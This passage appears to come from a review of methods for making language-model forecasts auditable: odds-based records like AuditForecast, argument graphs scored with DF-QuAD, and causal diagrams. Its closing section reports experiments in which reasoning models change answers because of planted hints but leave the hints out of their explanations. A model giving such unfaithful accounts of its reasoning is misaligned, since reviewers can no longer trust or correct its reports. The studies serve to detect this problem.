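Cao and colleagues tested how well the independence check prevents double counting, using the 43 per cent of events where it had led the agent to merge factors. The agent kept an average of 1.12 factors per forecast with the check and 2.62 without it. The Brier score on these events was 0.088 with the check and 0.104 without. Two stronger language models, used as judges, both put the rate of double counting at 12.7 per cent without the check. With the check, one put it at 5.8 per cent and the other at 8.7 per cent.

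Merging can also discard information, because related reports are often not exact copies. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, measured this loss with artificial puzzles that have an exact answer. In each puzzle, two sources issue three reports each, and each report is right 65 per cent of the time, a ratio of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9. Three agreeing reports from one source have a combined ratio of 1.9 if they are copies and 6.4 if their errors are independent. The researchers calculate a combined ratio of about 2.9 when the correlation between errors is 0.3, and 2.2 when it is 0.6.

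They then told four language models to count each source only once. When errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 puzzles, and their answers got worse by the equivalent of 0.044 on the Brier score. Claude Haiku 5.5 lost accuracy when errors were independent but gained about as much when the reports were copies. An agent using AuditForecast can avoid this loss by giving a merged factor a larger ratio than either part would get alone, but its instructions only tell it to merge factors.

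The independence check also looks only for shared causes, even though interactions between pieces of evidence can make the formula wrong too. Saturated ground and a forecast of heavy rain have different causes, but they can reinforce each other, because rain that would soak into dry ground runs off wet ground. Their combined ratio could therefore be higher than 2.0 × 1.5 = 3.0. A graph of causes can show this interaction, which a list of separate multipliers leaves out.

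### Results against a narrative agent and market prices

Cao and colleagues compared AuditForecast with a narrative agent, which alternates between searching and reasoning and then states a probability. They tested both on questions that were still open, so neither could find the answers online. The GPT-5.4 test used 831 questions: 562 from Polymarket and 220 from Kalshi, both prediction markets, and 49 from a benchmark called FutureX. The table gives Brier scores, and the market price is from the time of the forecast.

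| Model and market | Narrative agent | Market price | AuditForecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Polymarket | 0.1342 | 0.1494 | 0.1225 |
| GPT-5.4, Kalshi | 0.1028 | 0.1060 | 0.0870 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Polymarket | 0.1387 | 0.1494 | 0.1270 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Kalshi | 0.1280 | 0.1060 | 0.1074 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Polymarket | 0.1603 | 0.1617 | 0.1420 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kalshi | 0.1699 | 0.1166 | 0.1284 |

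AuditForecast beat the narrative agent in every row and the market in four of the six. On FutureX, GPT-5.4 scored 0.0922 with AuditForecast and 0.1274 with the narrative agent. In a separate test on 142 Polymarket questions, AuditForecast also beat three deep-research agents and cost less per question, although those agents search more widely and write longer reports.

The advantage was largest where a numerical model fitted the question. On Polymarket's stock questions, GPT-5.4 with AuditForecast scored 0.0950, and the market scored 0.1265. On Polymarket's sports questions, AuditForecast scored 0.2517 and the market 0.2540, both slightly worse than answering 0.5 every time. About two-thirds of the Polymarket questions (369 of 562) asked whether a value would cross a threshold, as in the Apple example. On these threshold questions, the base probability alone scored 0.0980, and adding the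 factors improved the score only to 0.0938.

The comparison with the market also needs to be treated cautiously. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note that a forecaster with web access may find the market's price and use it. An agent that only copied the price could not beat the market, but one that started from the price would seem to have contributed more to the forecast than it had. They also warn that one event can decide many questions, so a few lucky guesses may determine a ranking. This applies to the stock questions, since news about a ceasefire with Iran drove a broad market rally around 22 April 2026. Hundreds of questions from two months may therefore amount to far fewer independent tests.

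Cao and colleagues give no margins of error for the scores in the table. Murphy compared forecasts question by question and calculated such margins. On 200 market questions, his system had a better average score than market prices, but he could not distinguish the two in accuracy. All of AuditForecast's questions resolved within a week of the forecast, so the results provide little evidence about longer horizons.

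### What each step contributes

To find out which steps mattered, Cao and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time, using GPT-5.4 on 37 Polymarket events.

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Full AuditForecast | 0.0764 |
| Adding percentage points instead of multiplying odds | 0.0807 |
| Agent weighs the factors in prose and picks the final number | 0.0815 |
| No scope check | 0.0817 |
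| No independence check | 0.0824 |

Every change made the score worse, but 37 events are too few to support strong conclusions. If a single forecast for an event that did not happen had been 0.7 instead of 0.5, the average score would have risen by (0.49 − 0.25)/37 = 0.0065, more than any difference in the table. In another test on these events, the team had the agent search first and choose its numerical model afterwards. The agent then made about twice as many searches (23.9 against 11.7), a difference large enough to take seriously, and its base probabilities were less accurate (0.0882 against 0.0802).

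Other studies cast doubt on the odds calculation. Murphy tried updating with likelihood ratios estimated by the language model, and found this less accurate than letting the model revise its probability directly. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024. Prompting for Bayesian reasoning worsened the Brier score by 0.030 and moved forecasts further from 0.5. Prompting the models to start from the base rate improved the score by 0.011, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis. AuditForecast differs from that experiment because code does its arithmetic and, where possible, a numerical model supplies the starting point. Overall, the evidence for calculating a good base probability is stronger than the evidence for multiplying ratios afterwards.

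### The audit of stock forecasts

AuditForecast's reports have separate parts, so Cao and colleagues were able to study each part of GPT-5.4's stock price forecasts separately. In 91.8 per cent of these forecasts, the agent used the same kind of price model as in the Apple example. The forecasts differed mainly in whether the agent took the size of a typical price move from options prices, past movements or a mixture of both. A reviewer of such a forecast should probably check that input first.

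The team used a language model to audit the factors. The model received the outcome and the agent's report, searched the web for what had happened between the forecast and the deadline, and judged each ratio. It rated the direction correct for 73 per cent of factors and the size reasonable for 66 per cent. Overstated ratios were considerably more common than understated ones.

The auditor also looked for important factors that the agent could have known about, and found that the agent had included 74 per cent of them. Some of the factors it missed were in its own search results. For stock forecasts that resolved on 22 April, the agent often mentioned the Iran ceasefire in its search summary but made it a factor in only about half of the forecasts. The agent also missed factors that required combining several sources, such as a whole industry's shares moving together.

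These percentages are hard to interpret because the auditor knew the outcome. In the flood archive, the ratio of 2.0 for saturated ground is correct, yet two out of three storms on saturated ground caused no flood. An auditor who knew that the river had stayed low might well call the ratio overstated. Hindsight could explain some of the overstatement that Cao and colleagues found, and it also makes it easier to pick out the news that mattered. The auditor could answer that a ratio was hard to judge from a single case, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Brier scores improve when the agent adds its factors, which is better evidence that the ratios are useful on average because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of them.

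### Whether an outsider can check the record

People did little of the auditing. They reviewed the classification of methods for calculating base probabilities, while language models judged the factors and the double counting. Cao and colleagues did not test whether someone given a report before the deadline can find its mistakes.

The example reports suggest that an outside reader would find gaps in the reasoning. One report forecasts a baseball game on 24 April 2026 between the Seattle Mariners, who had won 42.3 per cent of their games, and the St Louis Cardinals, who had won 58.3 per cent. With those figures, the report's formula gives Seattle a base probability of 0.34, but the report has 0.47. The agent wrote that it had moved both teams' records towards 50 per cent because the season was young, but it didn't write by how much. To get 0.47, it would have had to remove about four-fifths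 of each record's distance from 50 per cent.

The report's two factors, Seattle's poor away record (0.90) and its stronger starting pitcher (1.60), raise a base of 0.47 to a forecast of 0.56, and a base of 0.34 to 0.43. The missing figure therefore determined which team was the favourite. Seattle won, and the adjustment may have been sensible, but a reviewer cannot assess it.

A second example, on whether the singer Olivia Dean would pass 206 million streams in a week, has a similar gap. The agent estimated 149 million streams on Spotify and multiplied by 1.45 to 1.55 to cover other services, which gives 216 to 231 million. The whole range is above the threshold, yet the base probability is only 0.72. The agent assumed "moderate variance" around the multiplier but gave no figure for that variance.

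A reader with a calculator can find both gaps, which would be much harder with a forecast in ordinary prose. However, the report must include every number used in the calculation, and AuditForecast's template has no field for the code the agent ran. Saving that code with the report would probably close most gaps of this kind.

Filling in a template with numbers does not by itself make a forecast checkable. Cao and colleagues also tested a looser template on 149 questions, in which the agent listed evidence, weighted each item and combined the weights without a fixed rule. The agent almost always started from 0.5 and added or subtracted the weights. The arithmetic was easy to follow, but nothing supported the starting point, and the forecasts scored worse than AuditForecast's on both markets.

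### Ratios that nobody has counted

The likelihood ratio of 0.85 for weak futures in the Apple forecast is the agent's judgement, though it looks like a measurement. It is the chance of weak overnight futures if Apple closes above $300, divided by the chance if it does not. AuditForecast prompts the agent only for the ratio, so a reviewer who doubts the 0.85 has nothing to compare it with. Prompting for both probabilities would at least show what the agent was claiming.

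The ratios are fairly stable between runs. Cao and colleagues ran the system five times on 50 events and grouped factors that meant the same thing in different words. With GPT-5.4, the factors within a group all pointed in the same direction in 86 per cent of groups, and their ratios typically varied by about 8 per cent. However, a model can repeat the same mistake in every run, so stable ratios may still be wrong. Even a ratio calculated from counted cases can be imprecise when there are few of them. If the ground had been saturated before five of the eight floods instead of six, the ratio would be 1.67 instead of 2.0.

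In the LEAP system, a language model looks at one item of evidence at a time and chooses a verbal label rather than a precise number. A fixed table then converts the label into probabilities. For one type of question, strong support means that the evidence has a probability of 0.85 if the answer is true and 0.15 if it is false, a ratio of 5.7. The figures in the table are conventions, but they are the same for every item, so a reviewer can argue about whether the support is strong instead of whether a ratio should be 1.4 or 1.5.

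Chen and colleagues also tested how much the strength of the evidence matters. On 60 tasks, LEAP's Brier score was 0.2057. Halving the weight of the evidence, by taking the square root of each ratio, gave 0.2166, and doubling it, by squaring each ratio, gave 0.2139. A single decision can be much more sensitive than that average. The three ratios in the flood forecast multiply to 2.4. Halving their weight lowers the probability from 0.375 to 0.28, and doubling it raises the probability to 0.59. If the agency would send its supplies at 0.5 but not at 0.3, its decision depends on how strong the evidence is, so the record should show the range from 0.28 to 0.59 alongside the 0.375.

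### When there is no base rate

When a question has no archive and no suitable numerical model, AuditForecast has the agent estimate the base probability from its best qualitative assessment. LEAP uses historical figures if they exist. Otherwise, it prompts a language model for a starting estimate from background knowledge, withholding the evidence so that it isn't counted twice. If that estimate is unreliable, LEAP starts from a neutral, cautious one instead.

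Removing the starting point affected LEAP more than removing any other part that Chen and colleagues tested. Without it, LEAP's Brier score on the 60 tasks rose from 0.2057 to 0.2808, worse than the 0.2689 of a language model that read all the evidence at once and gave a forecast. Some of the tasks asked about existing facts instead of future events, so the effect on forecasts alone may be larger or smaller.

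Starting from a neutral base probability of 0.50 can make a forecast badly wrong for rare events. With the same three ratios, a base probability of 0.05 gives a 0.11 chance of a flood, while 0.50 gives 0.71. If the agency had no archive, its software could state the combined ratio of 2.4 separately, mark the base probability as a judgement, and show the forecast for two or three plausible base probabilities. A local engineer who knew how often the river had flooded could then supply a better one without redoing the assessment of the evidence.

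## Records drawn as graphs of arguments and causes

In the odds calculation, every factor acts directly on the forecast, so it cannot record a doubt about one of the factors. For example, the agency's factor for spare reservoir capacity lowers the odds of a flood, but the dam operator's notice about a possible release is a reason to doubt that factor. An argument graph can record this doubt. It is a diagram of claims joined by links that mark support or attack, and a link can point to the forecast or to another argument.

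### How DF-QuAD combines arguments

Each argument starts with a base score between 0 and 1 for how convincing it is on its own. A fixed rule then works inwards from the outermost arguments, giving each a final strength that depends on what supports or attacks it. Most of the systems described below use DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate), a rule from 2016. The version here follows *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024).

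The rule first combines all the supporters of a claim into one number, S. If their strengths are s1 to sn, then:

S = 1 − (1 − s1) × (1 − s2) × … × (1 − sn)

It combines the attackers into a number A in the same way. A claim without supporters has an S of 0, and one without attackers has an A of 0. If b is the claim's base score, then:

final strength = b + (1 − b) × (S − A), if S is at least as large as A

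final strength = b − b × (A − S), if A is larger

Suppose the claim that the river will reach six metres has a base score of 0.5. The argument that the weather service expects heavy rain over the upper valley supports the claim with a strength of 0.8. The argument that the reservoir can hold back some of the water attacks it with a strength of 0.6.

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6

A reviewer notices that, according to the same bulletin, the storm may still pass to the north, and cuts the supporter to 0.4:

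0.5 − 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4

A second reviewer attacks the argument about the reservoir with a new argument, that the reservoir is almost full, which has a strength of 0.5. The attacked argument falls from 0.6 to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the claim rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.55.

The result of 0.55 measures how well the claim stands up to the arguments in the graph. It looks like a probability, but the rule doesn't tie it to how often such rivers flood. The agency could use its base probability of 0.20 as the claim's base score, but the 0.8 and the 0.6 would still be judgements of persuasiveness. Someone with an archive can check a likelihood ratio by counting cases, but can't check these judgements that way.

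Repeated evidence also inflates scores here. If the newspaper article that copies the bulletin enters the original graph as a second supporter at 0.8, S becomes 0.96 and the claim rises from 0.6 to 0.68.

### Language models that write the arguments

Freedman and colleagues built argumentative language models, in which a language model both writes the arguments about a claim and scores them. The model is prompted for one short argument for the claim and one against, and may decline if it can't produce a convincing one. It then rates its confidence, from 0 to 100 per cent, that each argument is valid and compelling. In a larger version, the model also writes a supporter and an attacker for each of those two arguments, which makes seven arguments including the claim. Ordinary code then uses DF-QuAD to combine the scores into a final strength for the claim, and the system labels the claim true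 if that strength is above 0.5.

The claim also needs its own base score. Freedman and colleagues tried two options, a neutral 0.5 and the model's stated confidence in the claim. They tested both on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true, and compared the results with direct answers and with chain-of-thought, in which the model writes reasoning steps before answering. The table gives the share of correct labels for the smaller graphs.

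| Model and claims | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | Graph, model's own base score | Graph, neutral base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, common misconceptions | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o mini, strategic reasoning | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o mini, medicine | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

Freedman and colleagues' conclusion that the graphs perform about as well as chain-of-thought is fair only for the version in which the model scores the claim itself. Across all eight models they tried, using a neutral score instead gave lower accuracy in 21 of 22 comparisons of the smaller graphs. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from the model's own score for the claim, which no argument in the graph supports, and a reviewer should look at that score first. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the claims were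 about existing facts, so accuracy on forecasts could differ.

### The formal meaning of contestability

A user who disagrees with a chatbot can object and ask again, but the new answer may not move in the direction of the objection. Freedman and colleagues define contestability as a property of the scoring rule that rules this out.

Freedman and colleagues call an argument pro if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks (including zero), and con if the number is odd. The argument that the reservoir is almost full is pro because it attacks an argument that attacks the claim, which makes two attacks. A rule has base score contestability if raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's final strength, and raising that of a con argument never increases it. It has argument relation contestability if the same is true of adding a pro or con argument.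 They prove that DF-QuAD has both properties.

The word "never" allows a correction to have no effect. If one supporter has a strength of 1, S is 1 and further supporters add nothing. Another rule, the quadratic energy model, satisfies a stricter version in which the result has to change.

Both properties hold whether or not the correction is right. In one of the published examples, a user noticed a fallacy in an attacking argument and cut its score from 0.9 to 0.5, which changed the system's answer from false to the correct label, true. A user who wrongly cut the score of a sound argument would have moved the answer just as reliably. The guarantee is still useful to an outside reviewer, because an accepted objection cannot be lost or have the opposite of its intended effect when the software recalculates.

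### Corrections that apply to later cases

A correction to one of these graphs helps only with the claim that graph was built for, because the model builds a new graph for each claim. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) present ArgEval, a system that builds general graphs once and reuses them. They call a method globally contestable if a correction to one case can improve its results on other cases of the same kind.

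ArgEval was tested on treatment choices for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model read four sets of clinical guidelines, listed the treatments, and built a graph of arguments for and against each one. Each argument has a condition, such as a minimum level of general health. For a new patient, the model only extracts the relevant details from the case description. Code then removes every argument whose condition the patient does not meet and applies DF-QuAD to the rest.

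The test used 360 invented patients and nine treatments, with correct labels from rules that an oncologist had reviewed. One version of ArgEval matched 80.1 per cent of the labels. The researchers then examined one patient for whom the system had ranked surgery and an intensive course of radiotherapy too highly. They adjusted the scores of the arguments about that radiotherapy and reworded two definitions so that the model would detect when a tumour's location rules out surgery. After these changes, the system matched 87.8 per cent of the labels across all the patients. The same language model had scored almost exactly as well without any graph, but its users would have had no shared set of arguments to correct.

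Conditions here were ideal for such a correction, because the researchers knew the right answers and only five characteristics distinguished the patients, so the same fault could recur in dozens of cases. Forecasting questions are usually less alike. A shared graph also spreads a wrong correction as widely as a right one. If the relief agency kept a general graph for floods and added the argument that a reservoir cannot hold back much water, it would need to limit that argument to reservoirs more than 90 per cent full. Otherwise, the correction would distort forecasts for every storm that arrived when the reservoir was low.

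### Graphs for forecasts, and a check on the forecaster

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a public web tool that draws argument graphs for yes-or-no questions. Its example is the claim that Ukraine will join the EU before 2030. A user can move a slider to change an argument's score, add an argument, or upload documents for the model to use, and the tool recalculates the result. The tool does not search for sources itself. *Retrieval and Argumentation Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2025) presents an earlier system that does. Several agents, which can use different language models, find sources and extract arguments from them, and the software combines the agents' graphs.

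A graph can also show when a forecaster's probability doesn't fit their own views of the arguments. *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (Irwin, Rago and Toni, 2022) describes a procedure built around this check, for groups of people or software agents. In its example, a group forecasts whether organisers would cancel or postpone the Tokyo 2020 Olympics. The group starts from an agreed forecast of 0.15. One member proposes 0.75, citing a poll in which 80 per cent of the Japanese public wanted the games cancelled.

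Others then argue that the figure should be lower or higher. Two arguments for a lower figure are that the poll is unreliable and that the authorities will ignore the public. One for a higher figure is that opposition parties will press for cancellation. Members add arguments for and against these three, and vote only on the arguments they have added, from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept). They cannot vote directly on whether the figure should go up or down, which makes it harder to back a conclusion without considering the reasons.

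The software treats a member's votes as base scores, gives each argument for a higher or lower figure a base score of 0.5, and applies DF-QuAD. It then calculates:

confidence score = average strength of the "higher" arguments − average strength of the "lower" arguments

Suppose one member, Alice, fully accepts that the pollster has a poor record. That raises the argument about the unreliable poll to 1. She rejects both objections to the argument that the authorities will ignore the public, so it stays at 0.5. She rejects the evidence that voters are receptive to the opposition, and gives 0.5 to the objection that the government is popular, which lowers the opposition argument to 0.25. Her score is:

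0.25 − (1 + 0.5) / 2 = −0.5

Because the score is negative, Alice's forecast must be below 0.75. The size of the score limits how far she can move, as a fraction of the proposal. Here she can go down by at most half, to 0.375. If she enters 0.2, the software blocks it until she changes her forecast, changes her votes, or adds an argument that everyone must then vote on. When all the forecasts pass, the software averages them, giving more weight to members with better past Brier scores.

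The check compares Alice's number with her stated views, so it doesn't show whether either is right, and she could adjust her votes until the number she wanted passed the check. The limit on how far a forecast can move from the proposal also works badly for rare events. If the proposal is 0.05, even a member with the maximum score of 1 could not forecast more than 0.10.

Irwin and colleagues tested the procedure by replaying four past debates from a public forecasting site, with 698 forecasts. Nobody had voted in those debates, so software inferred votes from the comments. It entered 0.5 whenever someone had not mentioned an argument, which was the most common case. The check rejected 82 per cent of the forecasts, and the software replaced each with the nearest one allowed. The overall Brier score improved from 0.217 to 0.204, or about 6 per cent. It improved on three questions but worsened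 on the fourth, from 0.174 to 0.216. Irwin and colleagues also claim an average improvement of 33 per cent, which does not follow from these figures.

Even the smaller gain may have little to do with argument. The researchers had set each proposal to the average forecast for the period, so the replacements moved unusual forecasts towards the average, which often improves accuracy by itself.

### Reasons and causes

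A support link means that one claim is a reason to believe another, which is different from one event causing another. The weather service's bulletin is a good reason to expect a flood, but suppressing the bulletin would not prevent the flood. Heavy rain is both a reason to expect a flood and a cause of one. If the agency only wants to know how likely the flood is, it can use any reliable sign, whether or not that sign is a cause. The difference matters when someone wants to prevent the flood, or when a reviewer asks what would happen if part of the record changed.

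A causal diagram represents events or quantities as points, with an arrow from each one to whatever it directly affects. Part of the diagram for the flood might be:

- storm track → rain in the upper valley → run-off → river level
- saturated ground → run-off
- run-off → reservoir level → dam gates → river level
- storm track → weather bulletin

No arrow leads from the bulletin to the river. Before anyone can calculate anything from the graph, the record must also describe how each point depends on the points with arrows into it. For run-off, this can include how rain and saturated ground reinforce each other. Separate likelihood ratios for rain and saturated ground leave that out.

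The diagram lets a reviewer ask what would happen if someone prevented an event. To see the effect of keeping the dam's gates shut, the reviewer deletes the arrow into the gates, sets them to shut and recalculates everything downstream of them. The rain and the run-off stay as they were. This gives a different answer from merely learning that the gates are shut, as some invented figures show:

| Run-off | Gates | Chance of this combination | Chance of a flood if it occurs |
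|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Open | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Heavy | Shut | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Light | Shut | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Overall, the chance of a flood is 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.65 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.475. Now suppose the agency learns that the gates have stayed shut:

(0.10 × 0.65 + 0.50 × 0.10) / 0.60 = 0.19

The chance is low mainly because shut gates are a sign of light run-off. But if the operator promises to keep the gates shut whatever happens, the promise is no evidence about the run-off, which is still heavy half the time:

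0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.375

The agency's record lists "the dam's gates stay shut" as an assumption but doesn't make clear which of these it means. A reviewer should ask, because the chance of a flood is about twice as high on one reading as on the other. From the second reading, a reviewer can also work out what a request to the dam operator could achieve, since a firm promise to keep the gates shut would lower the chance from 0.475 to 0.375.

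### How accurately language models extract causal links

Language models can draft a causal diagram from documents, but their accuracy varies widely. Researchers usually measure it with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of reported links that are correct) with recall (the share of correct links the model reports).

The best model in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) had an average F1 score of only 0.535 on passages from academic literature. If precision and recall were equal, nearly half the links it reported would be wrong, and it would miss nearly half the real ones. Cleaner material is easier for models. *NoisyCausal* (2026) reports scores above 0.85 for GPT-4 on examples with known graphs and no added noise. Smaller Llama models did much worse, and the results depended on the prompt's wording and the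 amount of noise added.

These scores also depend on what counts as a match. In *PubMedCausal* (2026), a small Llama model identified cause-effect pairs in biomedical texts. Its F1 score was 0.08 when its wording had to match the human annotation exactly, and 0.60 when similar wording was enough. The higher score is probably more relevant here, because a forecast's reviewer can usually accept a paraphrase.

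The study closest to the flood example is *Large Language Models for Causal Relations Extraction in Social Media* (2026), which used posts about disasters. The models received a list of variables and had to identify which ones caused which. They did better than random guessing, and in some cases a model returned no graph because the posts contained too little information. This is useful in a forecasting tool because returning no graph is less misleading than inventing one.

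Models can also produce causal links without a source document. *Large Causal Models from Large Language Models* (2025) describes DEMOCRITUS, a system that collects thousands of causal statements from a language model and joins them into large graphs. The reliability of such links is hard to predict. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested models on identifying causal links between named variables without a source text. One Qwen3 model had an F1 score of 0.84 on one network of variables but below 0.06 on another.

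In *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery*, Allein and Moens (2026) take a cause and an effect from a text and have models fill in the unstated steps between them. They check these steps against a database of 1,560 scientifically validated causal pairs. A forecaster of an unusual event is unlikely to have such a database, so the agency's software should mark each arrow in the graph with the sentence it came from or label it as the model's own addition.

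### Deleting arguments to see what the answer depended on

A reviewer can also ask what would change if part of an argument graph were removed. *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats the calculation of argument strengths as a causal model, since the strength of each argument helps determine the strength of the one it points to. Several copies of a language model act as experts who propose answers and argue about them, and a coordinating model assigns the base scores. The software then deletes one link, recalculates the result and reports the difference.

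In the original flood graph, the claim ended at 0.6. Deleting the argument about heavy rain leaves only the reservoir argument, which attacks the claim, and the claim falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. Deleting the reservoir argument instead raises the claim to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. The rain argument therefore contributed 0.4 to the result and the reservoir argument −0.3. These figures describe how the software reached its answer. They don't estimate how much the river would fall without the rain, which would require a causal diagram of the valley.

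Deleting one link at a time can make an important argument look unimportant if the graph contains a copy of it. With the newspaper's version of the bulletin added, the claim stands at 0.68. Removing either copy lowers it only to 0.6, while removing both lowers it to 0.2. Jin and colleagues reduce this problem by discarding new arguments that are too similar to existing ones. Their filter compares the content of the arguments but not the sources of their evidence, so it could also discard a second, independent report of the same fact.

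With GPT-4o mini, ARGORA answered 88.2 per cent of questions correctly on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 82.6 per cent for the best result without argument graphs. On medical exam questions it scored 81.6 per cent, slightly below the 82.2 per cent from a majority vote of three answers. When the experts disagreed, the arguments corrected more wrong answers than they introduced on six of the seven tests.

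Jin and colleagues also fabricated a report of a ransomware attack and gave it to ARGORA, which correctly classified it as fake, partly because the supposed attackers' web address contained the victim's name. Two other models, including one much larger than those ARGORA used, classified the report as genuine. This was a single case, and the researchers did not report a matching test on a genuine incident, so it is unclear how often ARGORA would reject a true report.

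In ARGORA, the coordinating model also judges the answers separately, without access to the graph's scores. If it selects a different answer with enough confidence, the software looks for a link whose deletion would make the graph produce that answer, and may change the final answer accordingly. The software chooses the link for this effect, even if nobody has found a fault in the argument. ARGORA's report lists these changes, and a reviewer should treat each one as an unexplained override. With DF-QuAD, the changes altered accuracy by no more than half a percentage point on any test.

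### Invented arguments and unreadable graphs

Readers can check the DF-QuAD arithmetic with a calculator, but a language model writes the arguments and chooses the scores. If it invents a fact about the dam and scores it 0.9, the forecast will be wrong even though the calculation is correct. Someone also has to choose the scoring rule. On a test of graduate-level science questions, ARGORA was right 45 per cent of the time with DF-QuAD and 48 per cent with another rule, though the researchers used the correct answers to pick the better rule.

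Models add links as well as arguments. In *CAF-Gen*, Baba and Chudziak (2026) had one language model convert 402 persuasive essays into more detailed argument graphs while another checked the output. Human annotators had already marked the claims and links in each essay, and the system was supposed to stay close to their structure. The graphs that passed the check kept 99.1 per cent of the annotators' links, but about a third of all the links in the output were new. Some of these may be real connections the annotators missed. A reviewer would have to read the essay to find out, which would use up some of the time the software was supposed to save.

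Graphs also grow quickly. Dejl, Gorur and Toni limit theirs to two levels below the claim to avoid overloading users, but allow up to four supporters and four attackers for each argument. A full graph has 1 + 8 + 64 = 73 arguments, each with a score to check. Freedman and colleagues suggest that users of a large graph could check only its most significant parts. Deletion tests like ARGORA's could identify those parts, but they rank arguments by their effect under the model's own scores, so a sound objection that the model scored near zero would rank at the bottom.

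## Whether the record shows what produced the forecast

The reasons a language model writes for its numbers may not be what produced them, even when the record shows all the arithmetic. A record is faithful if it shows what produced the forecast. An unfaithful record can still sound plausible, contain only true statements and cite sources that support them.

Suppose the relief agency uses simpler software, in which a language model reads the evidence and writes a probability with a rationale. The officer who types the question adds that the regional director is sure the town will flood. The software forecasts 0.70 and gives three reasons: saturated soil, a rising gauge and a bulletin about heavy rain. The argument is sensible, and the facts are correct and appear in the cited sources. But when a colleague deletes the remark about the director and runs the software again, the forecast falls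 to 0.41 and the software gives the same three reasons.

A reviewer who sees only the first record will examine the wrong things. Showing that the soil readings are a week old may barely change the forecast, because the readings had little influence on it. Nobody will ask what the director knows about the river, because the record doesn't mention the director.

### Experiments with planted hints

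Researchers test whether a model's explanation shows what produced its answer by planting an influence, seeing whether the answer changes, and checking whether the explanation mentions the influence. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts how Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by adding biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features systematically changed the models' answers but did not appear in their step-by-step explanations.

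For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a team at the AI company Anthropic added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it.

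Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of the six hints, which all pointed to the same wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from a stolen answer key. When a model switched to the hinted answer, a second language model judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

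Across 10,276 such switches, the models acknowledged the hint 70 per cent of the time, with individual models ranging from 40 to 90 per cent. Model size made little difference, but the type of hint mattered more. The rate was 79 per cent for the stolen key, 54 per cent for the professor and 36 per cent for the model's own supposed earlier answer. The last two hints are the most like those forecasting software will receive in use, where a user may mention a senior colleague's opinion or paste in last week's forecast.

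These rates are rough. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 per cent here, against 39 in the Anthropic study, and Young suggests that his blunter hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the difference. A second method of judging the same cases gave an overall rate of 83 per cent instead of 70. Each version was run only once, so some answers may have switched by chance rather than because of the hint, and not mentioning a hint that had no effect isn't a fault.

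A record may be even less likely to mention an influence that helped the forecast. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A prediction market's price is a helpful hint of this kind, and if a forecasting agent finds one, its record may attribute the forecast to other evidence.

What a reviewer finds also depends on whether they read the chain of thought or only the final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched each separately for words connected with the hint. In 55 per cent of 10,506 cases, the words appeared in the chain of thought but not in the answer. They appeared in both in 32 per cent and in neither in 12 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B used them in none of its 819 answers. A keyword search is crude, since a word such as "source" can appear for other reasons, but the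 imbalance is too large for incidental word use to explain.

A forecast record is normally part of the final answer, so a reviewer should ask for the chain of thought as well. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) describes a public archive of football forecasts that stores each forecast's short rationale separately from any reasoning trace, along with the exact prompt and the searches the model made. An archive like this would have preserved the officer's remark.

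Even a full chain of thought may not show what influenced a forecast, because the influence may act before the written reasoning begins. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin measured models' internal activity before the models had written any reasoning. From those measurements they could predict whether a model would use a hint, and their predictions were as accurate as those of a language model that read the whole chain of thought.

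All of these experiments use questions with known answers and planted hints. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) compares what current models write with what they judge, without planted hints. Zyskind took 40 research questions from newly accepted papers that had appeared after the models' training and asked each model whether anyone had already studied them. Each model first wrote an ordinary answer, then gave a yes or no and a probability in a new session with the same search results.

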